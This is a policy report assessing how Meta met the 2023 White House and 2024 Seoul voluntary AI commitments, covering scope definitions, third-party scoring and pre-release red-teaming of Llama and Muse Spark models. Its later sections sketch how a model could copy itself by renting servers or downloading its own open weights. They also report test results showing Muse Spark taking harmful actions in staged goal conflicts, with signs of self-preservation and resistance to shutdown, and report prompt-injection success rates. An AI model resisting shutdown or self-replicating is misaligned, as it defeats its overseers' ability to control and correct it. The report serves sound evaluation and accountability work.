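# Meta's Adherence to the 2023 White House and 2024 Seoul Voluntary AI Commitments

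## The pledges Meta signed and the models they cover

On 21 July 2023, Meta, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary pledges to the Biden administration, known as the White House commitments. On 21 May 2024, the opening day of an AI summit in Seoul, Meta and 15 other organisations signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments. These restated the eight practices and added a promise to publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which severe risks a developer tests for and what it does when they appear. On 29 September 2026, Meta also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors, as the Associated Press reported that month in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

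The 2023 and 2024 pledges carry no penalties. Whether Meta kept them depends on what they require and which of its models they cover.

### The eight White House commitments

The text that Meta signed is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. In plain words, the companies promised to:

1. Red-team their models, that is, test them by deliberately trying to make them fail or cause harm, with both their own staff and outside experts. The tests should look at help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, at cyberattacks, at control of tools and physical systems, at a model's capacity to copy itself, and at bias.
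2. Share information with other companies and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards, and set up or join a forum for common safety standards.
3. Protect proprietary and unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) against hackers and insiders, with access only for staff whose jobs require it.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws, through bounties, contests or prizes.
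5. Help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, through watermarks or data about a file's origin, and provide a tool that checks whether a given item came from the company's own system.
6. Publish a report with each significant new model, covering safety tests, limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses, and effects on society such as bias.
7. Give priority to research on societal risks, including discrimination and threats to privacy.
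8. Build advanced systems that help with large problems such as climate change and cancer detection, and support public education about AI.

Some of the pledges are much easier to check than others. A company either has a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, or it doesn't, but Pledge 7 has the companies "commit generally" to things like protecting children, and almost any large company could cite something it has done. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues found that the wording gave no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough, so they had to break the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators of their own to score the companies.

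### What the Seoul commitments added

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has two parts. One is a single paragraph in which the signatories affirm that they will "implement current best practices", followed by the eight White House practices in shortened form. The shortened versions omit much of the detail. For instance, red-teaming is now for "severe and novel threats", and bias is no longer listed as something to test for.

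The other layer is new. Eight paragraphs, numbered I to VIII, describe how a company should manage severe risks:

- Paragraph I requires risk assessments before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training.
- Paragraph II requires risk thresholds: levels of risk, set in advance, that the company would deem intolerable without adequate mitigation. Companies should explain how they chose the thresholds and give specific examples.
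- Paragraph III requires them to set out how they will keep risks below those thresholds.
- Paragraph IV requires a stated process for a model that meets or exceeds a threshold. In the extreme, companies promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation can bring the risk down.
- Paragraphs V and VI concern continued investment in these abilities, and internal governance: who is responsible, with what resources.
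- Paragraphs VII and VIII concern openness. Companies should report publicly on how they carry out the rest, except where that would raise risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial information, and should explain what part outsiders play, if any, in checking them.

The signatories were to show how they had done this by publishing a safety framework before the next summit, which France hosted in Paris in February 2025. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) gave the same deadline and quoted representatives of many of the signatories. In his statement, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, pointed to Llama 3, Meta's "latest state-of-the-art open source model", and to the case for "democratizing access", but did not mention thresholds.

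### Open release and Meta's models

Clegg's emphasis reflects the main difference between Meta and most of the other companies that signed in 2023. Those companies kept the weights of their best models private and sold access to the models, while Meta published its weights for anyone to download, a practice known as open release. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it, including by removing its safety training, and Meta cannot recall the weights once they are published.

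The pledges barely address the decision to release model weights. Ee and O'Brien wrote at the time, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, that the announcement had companies releasing weights "only when intended" without explaining how they should decide. They also pointed out that the pledges did not connect red-teaming results to release decisions. Paragraph IV of the Seoul text does make that connection, but only for risks above a company's own thresholds.

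Meta (2023) announced Llama 2, free for research and commercial use, three days before the White House ceremony. The Llama dates below come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models. Its pages for individual models include *Llama 3-70B*, *Llama 3.3 70B* and *Llama 4 Scout*.

| Model | Release | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 18 July 2023 | Open weights |
| Llama 3 | 18 April 2024 | Open weights |
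| Llama 3.1, up to 405B | 23 July 2024 | Open weights |
| Llama 3.3 | 6 December 2024 | Open weights |
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | 5–6 April 2025 | Open weights |
| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | Meta's apps; private preview for selected partners |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July 2026 | Hosted by Meta |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | Hosted by Meta |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August 2026 | Open weights |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September 2026 | Hosted by Meta |

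Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, called Muse Spark Meta's first release without open weights (*Muse Spark*, 2026). Meta said in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) that it hoped to open-source later versions. Four months later, it published the weights of a different model, Muse Glimmer, as the Hindustan Times reported in August 2026.

### The scope clause

Where the July 2023 pledges mention particular models, they apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text's examples of that frontier are OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for image generation, OpenAI's DALL-E 2, with no Meta model among them.

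Five of the eight pledges refer back to this clause with phrases such as "within scope" or "in scope":

- Pledge 1 promises red-teaming for major public releases of new models within scope.
- Pledge 3 protects the unreleased weights of models in scope.
- Pledge 4 offers bounties for systems within scope.
- Pledge 5 promises watermarks or origin data for publicly available systems within scope.
- Pledge 6 promises reports on significant new releases within scope.

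Pledges 2, 7 and 8 have no such phrase, so Meta's commitments on information sharing, research on societal risks and work on large social problems applied from the first day, whatever it released. A few general promises in the other five pledges are also not subject to the limit, such as advancing safety research (pledge 1) and working with industry bodies on ways of labelling AI content (pledge 5). The headings of these five pledges are broader than the paragraphs beneath them, so someone who read only the headings would think the companies had promised more than they did.

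The clause also doesn't specify whether "current" means as of July 2023 or as of each model's release. The first reading makes GPT-4 and its contemporaries a fixed threshold for all later models, while the second raises the threshold as the industry advances. The list of named models suits the fixed reading. That reading also makes better sense as policy, because under the other, a company that always trailed the leader by a month would never have any obligations under five pledges. The wording allows either reading, however.

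Eight more companies joined in September 2023 under different wording: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Their version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), compares a model with "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". This is a much stricter promise for a company behind the leaders, because it covers each new flagship model. Meta had signed the July wording and did not join the September group.

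The Seoul text uses a third test, covering general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A model that only equals the best existing ones is therefore covered by the Seoul commitments but not the White House ones, at least if the White House threshold is read as rising as models improve.

### Testing Meta's models against the three definitions

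None of the three texts specifies how to measure a model's overall power. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, is a reasonable substitute. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led that index for roughly a year after March 2023, so the July 2023 text implies GPT-4 as the threshold.

Llama 2 fails every version of the test. Epoch AI's *Llama 2-70B* gives it a score of 106, compared with 122 for GPT-4 and 117 for Claude 2. It was also released before Meta signed any of the pledges. In a post quoted in Digital Trends' *Meta unveils Llama 3.1, its biggest and best open source model yet*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later conceded that it had been "only comparable to an older generation of models behind the frontier".

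Llama 3.1 405B is the hard case. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* puts it at 128, third of the 67 models that Epoch tracked at the time. That is six points above GPT-4, so the White House pledges covered it on the fixed reading, though the margin is small given that the index's uncertainty ranges are several points wide. The pledges did not cover it on the moving reading, because Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a month older, scored 130, and OpenAI's GPT-4o also scored 128. Meta's own claims support the same conclusion, since they did not present the model as more powerful than the best available. Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) described it as "the first frontier-level open source AI model", with abilities to "rival" the best closed ones, and Zuckerberg called the Llama 3 generation "competitive with the most advanced models and leading in some areas". Rivaling the best models is very close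 to matching them, so if one takes Meta at its word, the Seoul commitments, by then two months old, did cover this model.

The results reverse for Llama 4. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* gives the stronger of the two models a score of 132, ten points above GPT-4, so the fixed reading of the White House text covers it. But Maverick ranked only 15th of 101 tracked models at its release, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in February 2025, scored almost 142. Because Maverick did not match or exceed the leading models, the first major Meta release after the Paris deadline may have fallen outside the Seoul commitments, which set that deadline.

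Muse Spark brought Meta close to the frontier again. Epoch AI scored it at 154.6. Six models already available in April 2026 scored higher, led by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro at 157.9, but Epoch's uncertainty ranges for the two models overlap. Artificial Analysis ranked it behind only Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In a technical post, Meta claimed "competitive performance" and reported testing the model under its own safety framework, so it evidently considered Muse Spark covered by that framework. The model probably meets the Seoul test but probably falls just short of the White House one, whose threshold rises as stronger models are released.

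| Model | Epoch score | White House, fixed at July 2023 | White House, moving frontier | September 2023 wording (not signed by Meta) | Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 106 | No | No | Predates it | Predates it |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 128 | Yes, narrowly | No | Yes | Yes, on Meta's own description |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 132 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Muse Spark | 155 | Yes | Probably not | Yes | Probably |

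The "moving frontier" column contains no clear yes. On that strictest reading, the parts of pledges 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 that concern particular models may never have applied to anything Meta released in this period. Muse Spark 1.1 is one possible exception. *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026) reported Meta's claim that it surpassed earlier products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Independent results suggest that its successors were not at the frontier. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked version 1.2 fifth on a test of real-world work tasks, where it had gained 260 points on 1.1, and Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* gave the next version a score below the median for models at a similar price. To rely on the strictest reading, Meta would have to be modest about its models' benchmark results, and its marketing has not always been.

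There are reasons not to rely too heavily on the strict reading, under which most of the pledges never applied to Meta. According to Wang and colleagues, MIT Technology Review asked the original seven signatories in 2024 how they had addressed each commitment, and all but Inflection replied. Meta's reply fits poorly with the strict reading. Wang and colleagues also scored every company on its flagship model without asking whether that model led the industry.

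A language benchmark can't determine the scope of two of the pledges. For image generators, the bar in July 2023 was DALL-E 2, a 2022 model, so on the fixed reading a fairly ordinary product could fall under pledge 5. Pledge 3 concerns weights that a company has not released. If Meta ever held an unreleased model stronger than anything on the market, the pledge covered it, and outsiders would have had no way to know.

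The Seoul text changes the scope again. It limits every reference to "AI models or systems" to frontier ones, but the shortened practices on information sharing, outside reporting of flaws and AI-generated content do not refer to models. Pledges 4 and 5, which the scope clause restricted in 2023, therefore have only a general link to "frontier AI safety" in 2024, while pledges 7 and 8 now mention frontier models explicitly. The promise to publish a framework applies to the organisation itself, so Meta was due to publish one by February 2025 regardless of how capable its models were.

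### How long the pledges last, and who checks them

Under the July 2023 text, the companies intend their pledges to stay "in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The text does not specify which country's regulations would count, or whether a rule on one issue would end all eight pledges or just the one it overlaps. These ambiguities matter more now that some jurisdictions have passed laws on similar subjects. The Seoul text has no expiry clause, but it lets companies change their approach if they publish the change and their reasons.

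Wang and colleagues note that President Trump's January 2025 repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI did not undo the White House commitments. The commitments were older than the order, which Biden issued in October 2023, and separate from it.

The White House created no mechanism to monitor the companies' public pledges or report the outcome to the public, which Wang and colleagues call a design flaw. Only pledge 6, on public reporting, requires a company to publish much about its conduct, though pledge 1 includes a smaller duty to disclose red-teaming procedures. The Seoul text goes slightly further, since paragraph VII has companies share more detailed information with their home governments "as appropriate", but each signatory still describes its own compliance. The update log on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has two entries,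 one for the original publication and one, dated 7 February 2025, for the addition of more signatories.

Any judgement of Meta's record therefore rests on what Meta and others have chosen to publish. Four verdicts fit that situation:

- **Met**: public evidence shows that Meta kept the pledge.
- **Met on Meta's own reading**: Meta kept the pledge only if one accepts its interpretation of the words. A company that offered no bounty because none of its systems led the industry would belong here.
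- **Missed**: public evidence shows that Meta broke the pledge.
- **Not verifiable**: public evidence cannot decide the matter.

Wang and colleagues give a company zero on an indicator whether it did nothing or did the work without publishing anything about it. They acknowledge that their scoring doesn't separate these cases. The rule is defensible for a public index but too blunt for assessing a single company, especially on security, where a firm may have good reasons not to disclose its defences.

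## What the public record contains and how it has been scored

In October 2023, three months after signing the White House commitments, Meta published its main public account of how it was keeping them. The UK government, which was about to host an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, had asked leading developers to describe their safety policies in nine areas (UK government, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, 2023). Six companies published answers: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta (UK government, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*).

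### Meta's 2023 overview

In its answer, Meta wrote that it had joined the commitments because they reflected "the things that we have been building into our products for years". The sentence appears four times in the document, including just before Meta's answers on information sharing (pledge 2), weight security (pledge 3) and outside reporting of flaws (pledge 4), the only pledges it cited by number. Meta's claim may well be true. If it is, signing changed little at the company, and the effect of the pledges is very hard to measure because Meta's practices would look the same before and after.

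Most of the evidence in the overview concerns Llama 2. Meta pointed to the model's research paper, model card, licence, list of prohibited uses and developer guide. It also described red-teaming by employees, contractors and outside vendors, and a public event at the DEF CON hacker convention in August 2023, where more than 2,500 people tested models from several companies. Llama 2 falls outside the scope clause on any reading, so the overview is decent evidence of how Meta worked in the summer of 2023, but not of how it applied the pledges to a model they covered.

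Meta cited the Llama 2 documents in response to pledge 2, treating publication as a way of sharing information with companies and governments. Wang and colleagues did not count publication, giving credit on that pledge only for sharing that went beyond public disclosure.

On weight security, Meta mostly made promises. It said it "will limit access" to weights and "will have in place" a programme to detect insider threats, though one sentence describes such programmes as already running. Meta also limited the promises to "frontier AI systems as defined in the White House Commitments". It had not applied that limit to Llama 2, which it presented as evidence that it was keeping the pledges without discussing whether they covered the model.

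The overview has some gaps. One of the nine areas was "responsible capability scaling", a framework for managing risk as models become more capable. Meta described how it had tested Llama 2 but named no level of capability or risk at which it would hold a model back. It also wrote nothing about climate change or cancer detection, two of the examples in pledge 8.

### The first anniversary

Meta replied to the July 2024 survey in MIT Technology Review, for which Melissa Heikkilä also asked outside researchers for comment. According to Wang and colleagues, she found evidence of technical work such as red-teaming and watermarking, and of investment in safety research, but less evidence of information sharing, outside reporting of flaws and public reporting. The Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024) gives a similar summary and adds that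 it was unclear what the commitments had changed.

This exercise was useful but provided limited evidence, because the companies gave brief answers and chose what to mention. Heikkilä noted that nobody had yet carried out a comprehensive evaluation.

Another review from the same anniversary, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, reports that, according to a Meta spokesperson, the company did not specifically test whether its models could copy themselves, although pledge 1 lists this among the things to test for. The spokesperson added that Meta did test for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be considered a precursor. This direct answer to a reporter is better evidence of whether Meta tested for self-copying than anything in the overview.

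Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who had assessed the companies for the site AI Lab Watch, told Transformer that most of them technically met most of the commitments, though often weakly. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy advocacy group, said the companies had "the trappings" of responsible development without much follow-through, and that outsiders did not know the results of their red-teaming.

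### How Wang and colleagues scored the companies

The most thorough assessment is a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, four researchers from Brown, Harvard and Stanford. They took the wording of their 30 indicators directly from the July 2023 text. Pledge 7, for instance, became four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, takes steps to advance privacy, and takes steps to protect children. The researchers applied the indicators to the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and to Apple, which joined in July 2024, for a total of 480 judgements.

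The researchers accepted only material that companies had deliberately published about themselves by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports, model cards, bug bounty pages and usage policies. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis because they considered it fairer for each company to control its own score. After going through each company's main documents, they ran a script on Perplexity, an AI search engine, that asked what the company had done on each indicator since the beginning of 2023, and then checked the pages it returned.

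Two of the researchers scored all 480 pairs separately, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team discussed and settled the other 117. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, which seems generous. About half of the final answers were yes, so two people answering at random would agree about half the time. The scorers' agreement was therefore only about halfway between chance and perfect. At that rate, they would have initially disagreed on around seven of a company's 30 scores.

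The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the pledges and on how much detail each company published. They refined their criteria as they worked, deciding, for example, that a company "empowers" its trust and safety team only if it names the team and documents that the team has adequate resources or the authority to act. Other people could reasonably have chosen different criteria.

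### Meta's result

Meta satisfied 20 of the 30 indicators, or 66.7%. In the conference version of the paper, Wang and colleagues gave it the same score as Amazon and a lower one than OpenAI (83.3%), Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Meta's score was well above the average of a little over 50% for all 16 companies, and slightly below the 69.0% average for the seven that signed in July 2023.

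| Pledge | Indicators Meta satisfied | Meta | Average of 16 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | 2 of 3 | 67% | 35% |
| 2. Information sharing | 3 of 4 | 75% | 50% |
| 3. Weight security | 0 of 3 | 0% | 17% |
| 4. Outside reporting of flaws | 1 of 2 | 50% | 34% |
| 5. Labelling AI-generated content | 4 of 4 | 100% | 92% |
| 6. Public reporting | 5 of 7 | 71% | 64% |
| 7. Research on societal risks | 3 of 4 | 75% | 55% |
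| 8. Society's greatest challenges | 2 of 3 | 67% | 35% |
| Total | 20 of 30 | 67% | 52% |

Meta satisfied 6 of the 12 indicators for the first four pledges (2 of 3, 3 of 4, 0 of 3 and 1 of 2). It satisfied 14 of the 18 indicators for the other four pledges, or 78% (4, 5, 3 and 2 by pledge). Comparing these two subtotals with those of the other leading companies shows where Meta fell behind.

| Company | Pledges 1–4 (of 12) | Pledges 5–8 (of 18) | Total (of 30) |
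|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11 | 14 | 25 |
| Anthropic | 11 | 13 | 24 |
| Google | 7 | 16 | 23 |
| Microsoft | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Meta | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Amazon | 6 | 14 | 20 |

On pledges 5 to 8, Meta did as well as OpenAI and Microsoft and slightly better than Anthropic. It scored lower than those three companies overall entirely because of the first four pledges, which deal most directly with dangerous capabilities and theft. Pledge 5 hardly separates the companies, since 14 of the 16 got full marks, many of them automatically because they made no audio or image generators. Meta does make such generators and earned its four points on evidence.

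The totals also depend on the weighting. Every indicator counts equally, so pledge 6, with seven indicators, counts 3.5 times as much as pledge 4, with two. Wang and colleagues also give an average in which each pledge counts equally. On that measure, Meta drops to 63% and moves ahead of Amazon, at 61%.

### Limits of the score

A company that discloses nothing gets the same score as one that does nothing, so Meta's three zeros on weight security are the hardest to interpret. Without those three indicators, Meta would have 20 of 27, the same as Microsoft. But at least one company satisfied each of the three, so companies evidently can publish something useful on the subject.

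Several of the zeros also depend on an old document. Wang and colleagues cite Meta's 2023 overview, which was 14 months old by the cut-off date, for seven of the company's 30 scores. Five of those seven are zeros, and they account for half of the points Meta lost. Anthropic had a web page that listed each of its voluntary commitments and what it had done to meet them, and Wang and colleagues recommend that other companies do the same.

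The rule against third-party evidence excluded the spokesperson's answer to Transformer about self-replication. Meta lost the point for coverage of risks anyway, because the researchers found no evidence that it had tested for this, but its score looks the same as that of a company that had never discussed the matter. Wang and colleagues were also lenient in places, giving credit for constructive steps even where a company's other conduct conflicted with them. Their example is Meta, which got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

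A yes score is not evidence that the pledges had any effect. Both points Meta earned on pledge 8 rest on documents it published in 2022, the year before it signed. A company can keep a promise to support research by continuing an existing partnership, but it can't have started that partnership in response to the promise. Wang and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest requiring companies to report, six months after signing, what they did for each commitment, partly to make clear what they would have done anyway.

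To score Meta's public reporting (pledge 6), the researchers used the model card for Llama 3.3, which Meta had released 25 days before the cut-off. The score therefore does not reflect what Meta published about Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model released in July 2024.

Wang and colleagues score only flagship models, which they justify partly by the September 2023 wording that Meta did not sign. The strictest reading of the July scope clause would exclude most of the indicators for pledges 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6, leaving the 11 for pledges 2, 7 and 8 and one on working with industry on labelling standards. Meta satisfied 9 of those 12, so its score would rise from 67% to 75%, mainly because its three zeros on weight security would no longer count.

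The evidence also stops before Meta published its safety framework and released Llama 4 and the Muse models. Wang and colleagues did not score the Seoul commitments. Their study appears to be the latest systematic scoring of the eight White House pledges, and the conference version, published later in 2025, used the same cut-off. Meta's conduct since January 2025 therefore has no comparable score.

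Meta's total is 66.7% throughout, but some of the other published numbers are inconsistent. The average for all companies is 52% in the full version of the paper, but 54% in the abstract of the conference version and 53.3% in its main text. The average for weight security is 17% in both abstracts and 22.9% in the main text of the conference version, although the individual company scores average 16.7%. In the full version, Anthropic and Microsoft each score 83.3% in the text, but 80% and 73% respectively in the chart.

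One error concerns Meta's zero for limiting access to model weights. The researchers repeated their justification for the insider threat indicator word for word, so they give no separate reason for this score. The zero is probably still right, since Meta's overview only promised to limit access in future. If it were wrong, Meta would have 21 of 30, or 70%, one indicator ahead of Amazon and one behind Microsoft.

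## Red-teaming before release

Pledge 1 commits Meta to have its own staff and independent experts red-team every major release that the scope clause covers. Under the White House text, this testing should give "significant attention" to five risks: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; a model's use of tools and other systems; self-replication; and societal harms such as bias.

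The text doesn't set a number of testers or specify what result should stop a release. It also leaves open whether a company should test the model as released or as a hostile user might alter it. This distinction matters much more for Meta's open releases than for models available only through a company's own servers.

### Llama 2 and the 2023 public challenge

Meta released Llama 2 three days before it signed the White House commitments, so they did not apply to that release, but its tests are a baseline for judging later ones. According to Meta's paper on the model, more than 350 people took part in the red-teaming, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud, misinformation, law and civil rights. They wrote prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, and Meta used the results to retrain the model. Meta measured progress by the number of successful prompts one tester could write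 in an hour, which fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds for the smallest version.

Meta also tested the model on nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It called the findings marginal and said it had dealt with them, but gave little detail. The red-teaming focused on the model's answers in English, although some prompts were in other languages. Meta noticed that the chat model could work out how to call tools it had never learned to use. Meta acknowledged that this ability raised safety concerns and encouraged other researchers to red-team it.

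In August 2023, Meta was one of eight companies that supplied models for the public challenge at the DEF CON hacker convention. The organisers later reported 2,244 participants, fewer than the 2,500 in Meta's account, and more than 17,000 conversations on 21 topics. Each participant had a short session and didn't know whose model they were using. Short sessions like these are a good way to find everyday failures, such as false claims about politicians, but a poor way to find out whether a model could help a trained chemist. The event took place more than three weeks after Meta published the weights of Llama 2, so it could not have affected that release.

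### The Llama 3 uplift studies

When Meta released the first Llama 3 models in April 2024, it said that outside experts had run an uplift test on chemical, biological and similar weapons. Uplift is how much a model improves someone's ability to do harm compared with other available tools, in this case web search. Three months later, Meta released Llama 3.1 with a technical paper that described two uplift studies in more detail.

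In the chemical and biological study, teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious attack. Some teams had no formal training, and others had some training and practical experience in science or operations. The control teams could use only the internet. The other teams also had a Llama 3 model with web search, code execution and a library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Specialists scored each plan on four stages of an attack, from acquiring an agent to delivering it, using measures such as scientific accuracy and likelihood of success.

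Meta found no significant uplift overall, for the 70B or 405B model separately, or in chemical or biological scenarios separately. It concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of increasing chemical or biological attacks.

The cyber study involved 62 volunteers from inside Meta, half of them experienced in offensive security and half novices. Each volunteer tried one hacking challenge with only the internet, then a different challenge of similar difficulty with both the internet and Llama 3 405B. Meta compared how many phases of the attack they completed and found no significant improvement for either group.

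These studies are the strongest evidence that Meta took pledge 1 seriously in 2024, because they tested what people could do with the model rather than what it would output. However, Meta said it had checked that the weapons study was large enough to analyse but did not give the number of teams or their scores, so outsiders can't tell how large an effect the study could have missed. The study also tested only written plans. In the cyber study, every volunteer did the first challenge without the model and the second with it. Practice on the first challenge would tend to make the model look more helpful, which makes the null result somewhat more convincing, but tiredness would do the opposite.

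Meta also tested whether the models could carry out a cyberattack on their own. It gave the 70B and 405B models control of one computer and had them try to break into another, as in a ransomware attack. In 20 runs with the 70B model and 23 with the 405B, the models mapped the network and found open ports, but every attempt to exploit a weakness failed.

The ordinary red-teaming of Llama 3 drew on experts in cybersecurity, adversarial machine learning and content policy, and on people who knew particular languages and markets. This time it also covered tool use. The red team found ways to steer early versions of the model into unsafe tool calls, and Meta described the general types in its paper.

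### Llama 3.3 and Llama 4

Meta published much less about its next major text models. The December 2024 model card for Llama 3.3 covered three severe risks: cyberattacks, child safety, and chemical, biological and similar weapons. For the cyber and weapons risks, the card described studies of the Llama 3 family as a whole and apparently no new uplift study of Llama 3.3 itself. This may have been reasonable because Llama 3.3 was the same size as a model Meta had already tested, but Meta had improved it through further training, which is a reason to test again.

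Meta released Llama 4, a new generation of models, without a technical paper like the one for Llama 3. In the model card, Meta said it had used expert-designed tests to assess whether the models could help people plan or carry out attacks with chemical, biological and similar weapons. For cyber risks, it identified the abilities a model would need to make a catastrophic attack possible, then built challenges to test for them. It concluded that Llama 4 did not plausibly enable such an attack. Meta also used an automated system that simulates a moderately skilled attacker over several turns of conversation, which frees human testers to work on newer problems.

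For Llama 4, Meta published little beyond its conclusion on weapons, omitting the number of testers and their scores. The Llama 3 paper gave enough detail for readers to criticise the design of its studies.

### Self-replication and tool use

Wang and colleagues split pledge 1 into three indicators, and Meta satisfied two. It earned the point for internal red-teaming because its own teams had tested for misuse, societal risks and national security concerns, and the one for external red-teaming because it had taken part in the DEF CON challenge and worked with outside experts. Microsoft missed the external point because it described building up outside red-teaming but did not make clear whether outsiders had tested its models.

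Meta failed the indicator on coverage of risks. Wang and colleagues found that the company had described testing for weapons production and privacy violations, among other risks, but they found no evidence of red-teaming for self-replication or for the effects of system interaction and tool use. Of the 16 companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI passed. Amazon failed because of the same two gaps as Meta, and Microsoft failed because of the gap on self-replication.

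Part of this judgement is probably too harsh. The researchers cited only Meta's 2023 overview, which predates Llama 3. The Llama 3 paper, which Meta published five months before their cut-off date, covers red-teaming for tool use, and in the ransomware test a model operated a computer on its own. Neither test involved physical equipment, but they covered much of what this part of the pledge describes. Correcting this would not have changed Meta's score, because it would still have lost the point for the gap on self-replication.

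Meta's spokesperson had already confirmed that gap to Transformer in 2024, but said the company's tests of autonomous cyber capabilities might be a precursor. This argument has some merit. A model that spreads by breaking into computers needs hacking skills, and Llama 3.1 405B failed every attempt to break into a vulnerable machine, so it was unlikely to be able to spread this way.

A model could also copy itself without hacking, by renting a server with money or credentials it had obtained, then installing and running a copy there. The skills this requires are closer to a system administrator's than a hacker's. Open release also removes one obstacle, because a Llama model could download its own weights from a public website, while a model with private weights would have to steal them first. Meta therefore had more reason than most companies to test the remaining steps.

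### What Meta tested in Muse Spark

Meta gave far more detail about its tests of Muse Spark, the hosted model it released in April 2026. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which Meta defines as people losing the ability to direct or shut down AI systems and being unable to regain it.

Meta's own teams did most of the testing. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, ran its own evaluations. An outside red team found a handful of ways past the model's safeguards, and Meta blocked most of them before launch. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*, Meta's scientists also ran PropensityBench, a test that researchers at the university and Scale AI had built.

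The chemical and biological results were the most serious. Muse Spark scored substantially above human experts on questions about biology and laboratory troubleshooting. Meta also tested it on practical obstacles to an attack, such as acquiring, producing and delivering an agent. Meta could not rule out that the model would contribute substantially to an attack if released without safeguards, and classed the unprotected model as high risk. It then added refusals, systems to detect persistent misuse, and long-term monitoring of suspicious users, and judged the remaining risk to be moderate or lower. The deployed system refused 98% of one set of hazardous biology requests, compared with 59% to 95% for three rival models.

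Meta focused this work on people seeking known types of weapon and postponed a full assessment of whether the model could help a well-resourced group develop a new biological weapon. Its paper also has no section on radiological weapons, which the pledge lists alongside biological and chemical ones.

Muse Spark was weaker at hacking. It solved 65% of CyBench, a standard set of challenges, compared with the 93% that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.6 on almost the same set. It solved none of the ten scenarios in a harder test. For loss of control, Meta checked whether the model could speed up AI research so much that safety testing fell behind. The model won medals in 16% of the machine learning competitions it was tested on, far below the 60% that Meta treated as a warning sign, but it beat published human results on 5 of 20 research tasks.

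The report also covers tool use at length. In the table below, each figure is a percentage, and a lower one is safer.

| What Meta measured | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with harmful multi-step tasks (AgentHarm) | 26.0 | 10.2 | 8.2 | 21.6 |
| Compliance with harmful cyber tasks | 2.4 | 2.7 | 8.5 | 5.6 |
| Success of hidden instructions planted in material the model reads (AgentDojo) | 11.7 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
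| Success of similar attacks in an outside company's test (ART) | 6.7 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Harmful actions in staged conflicts with the model's goals | 47.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 51.4 |

These results are mostly poor for Meta. The company called most of the work on misuse and planted instructions a baseline for the future, because the attacks assume that users can connect outside tools to the model, which the Meta AI app did not allow at launch. That is a fair reason to release the model in the app, but the results would matter much more once Meta gave the model those tools.

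One chemical and biological test had the model automate liquid handling in a laboratory, which comes closer to controlling physical equipment than anything in Meta's accounts of the Llama models. Self-replication, however, has no section, and Meta's summary of loss-of-control risks does not list it. The tests of software engineering and autonomous research cover some of the skills a model would need to self-replicate, and the staged conflicts cover some of the motive, since Meta reported signs of self-preservation and resistance to being shut down. Meta could again call these tests of precursors, as its spokesperson did in 2024. Bias and discrimination have no section either, although Meta tested for flattery and for how well the model reflects different cultures.

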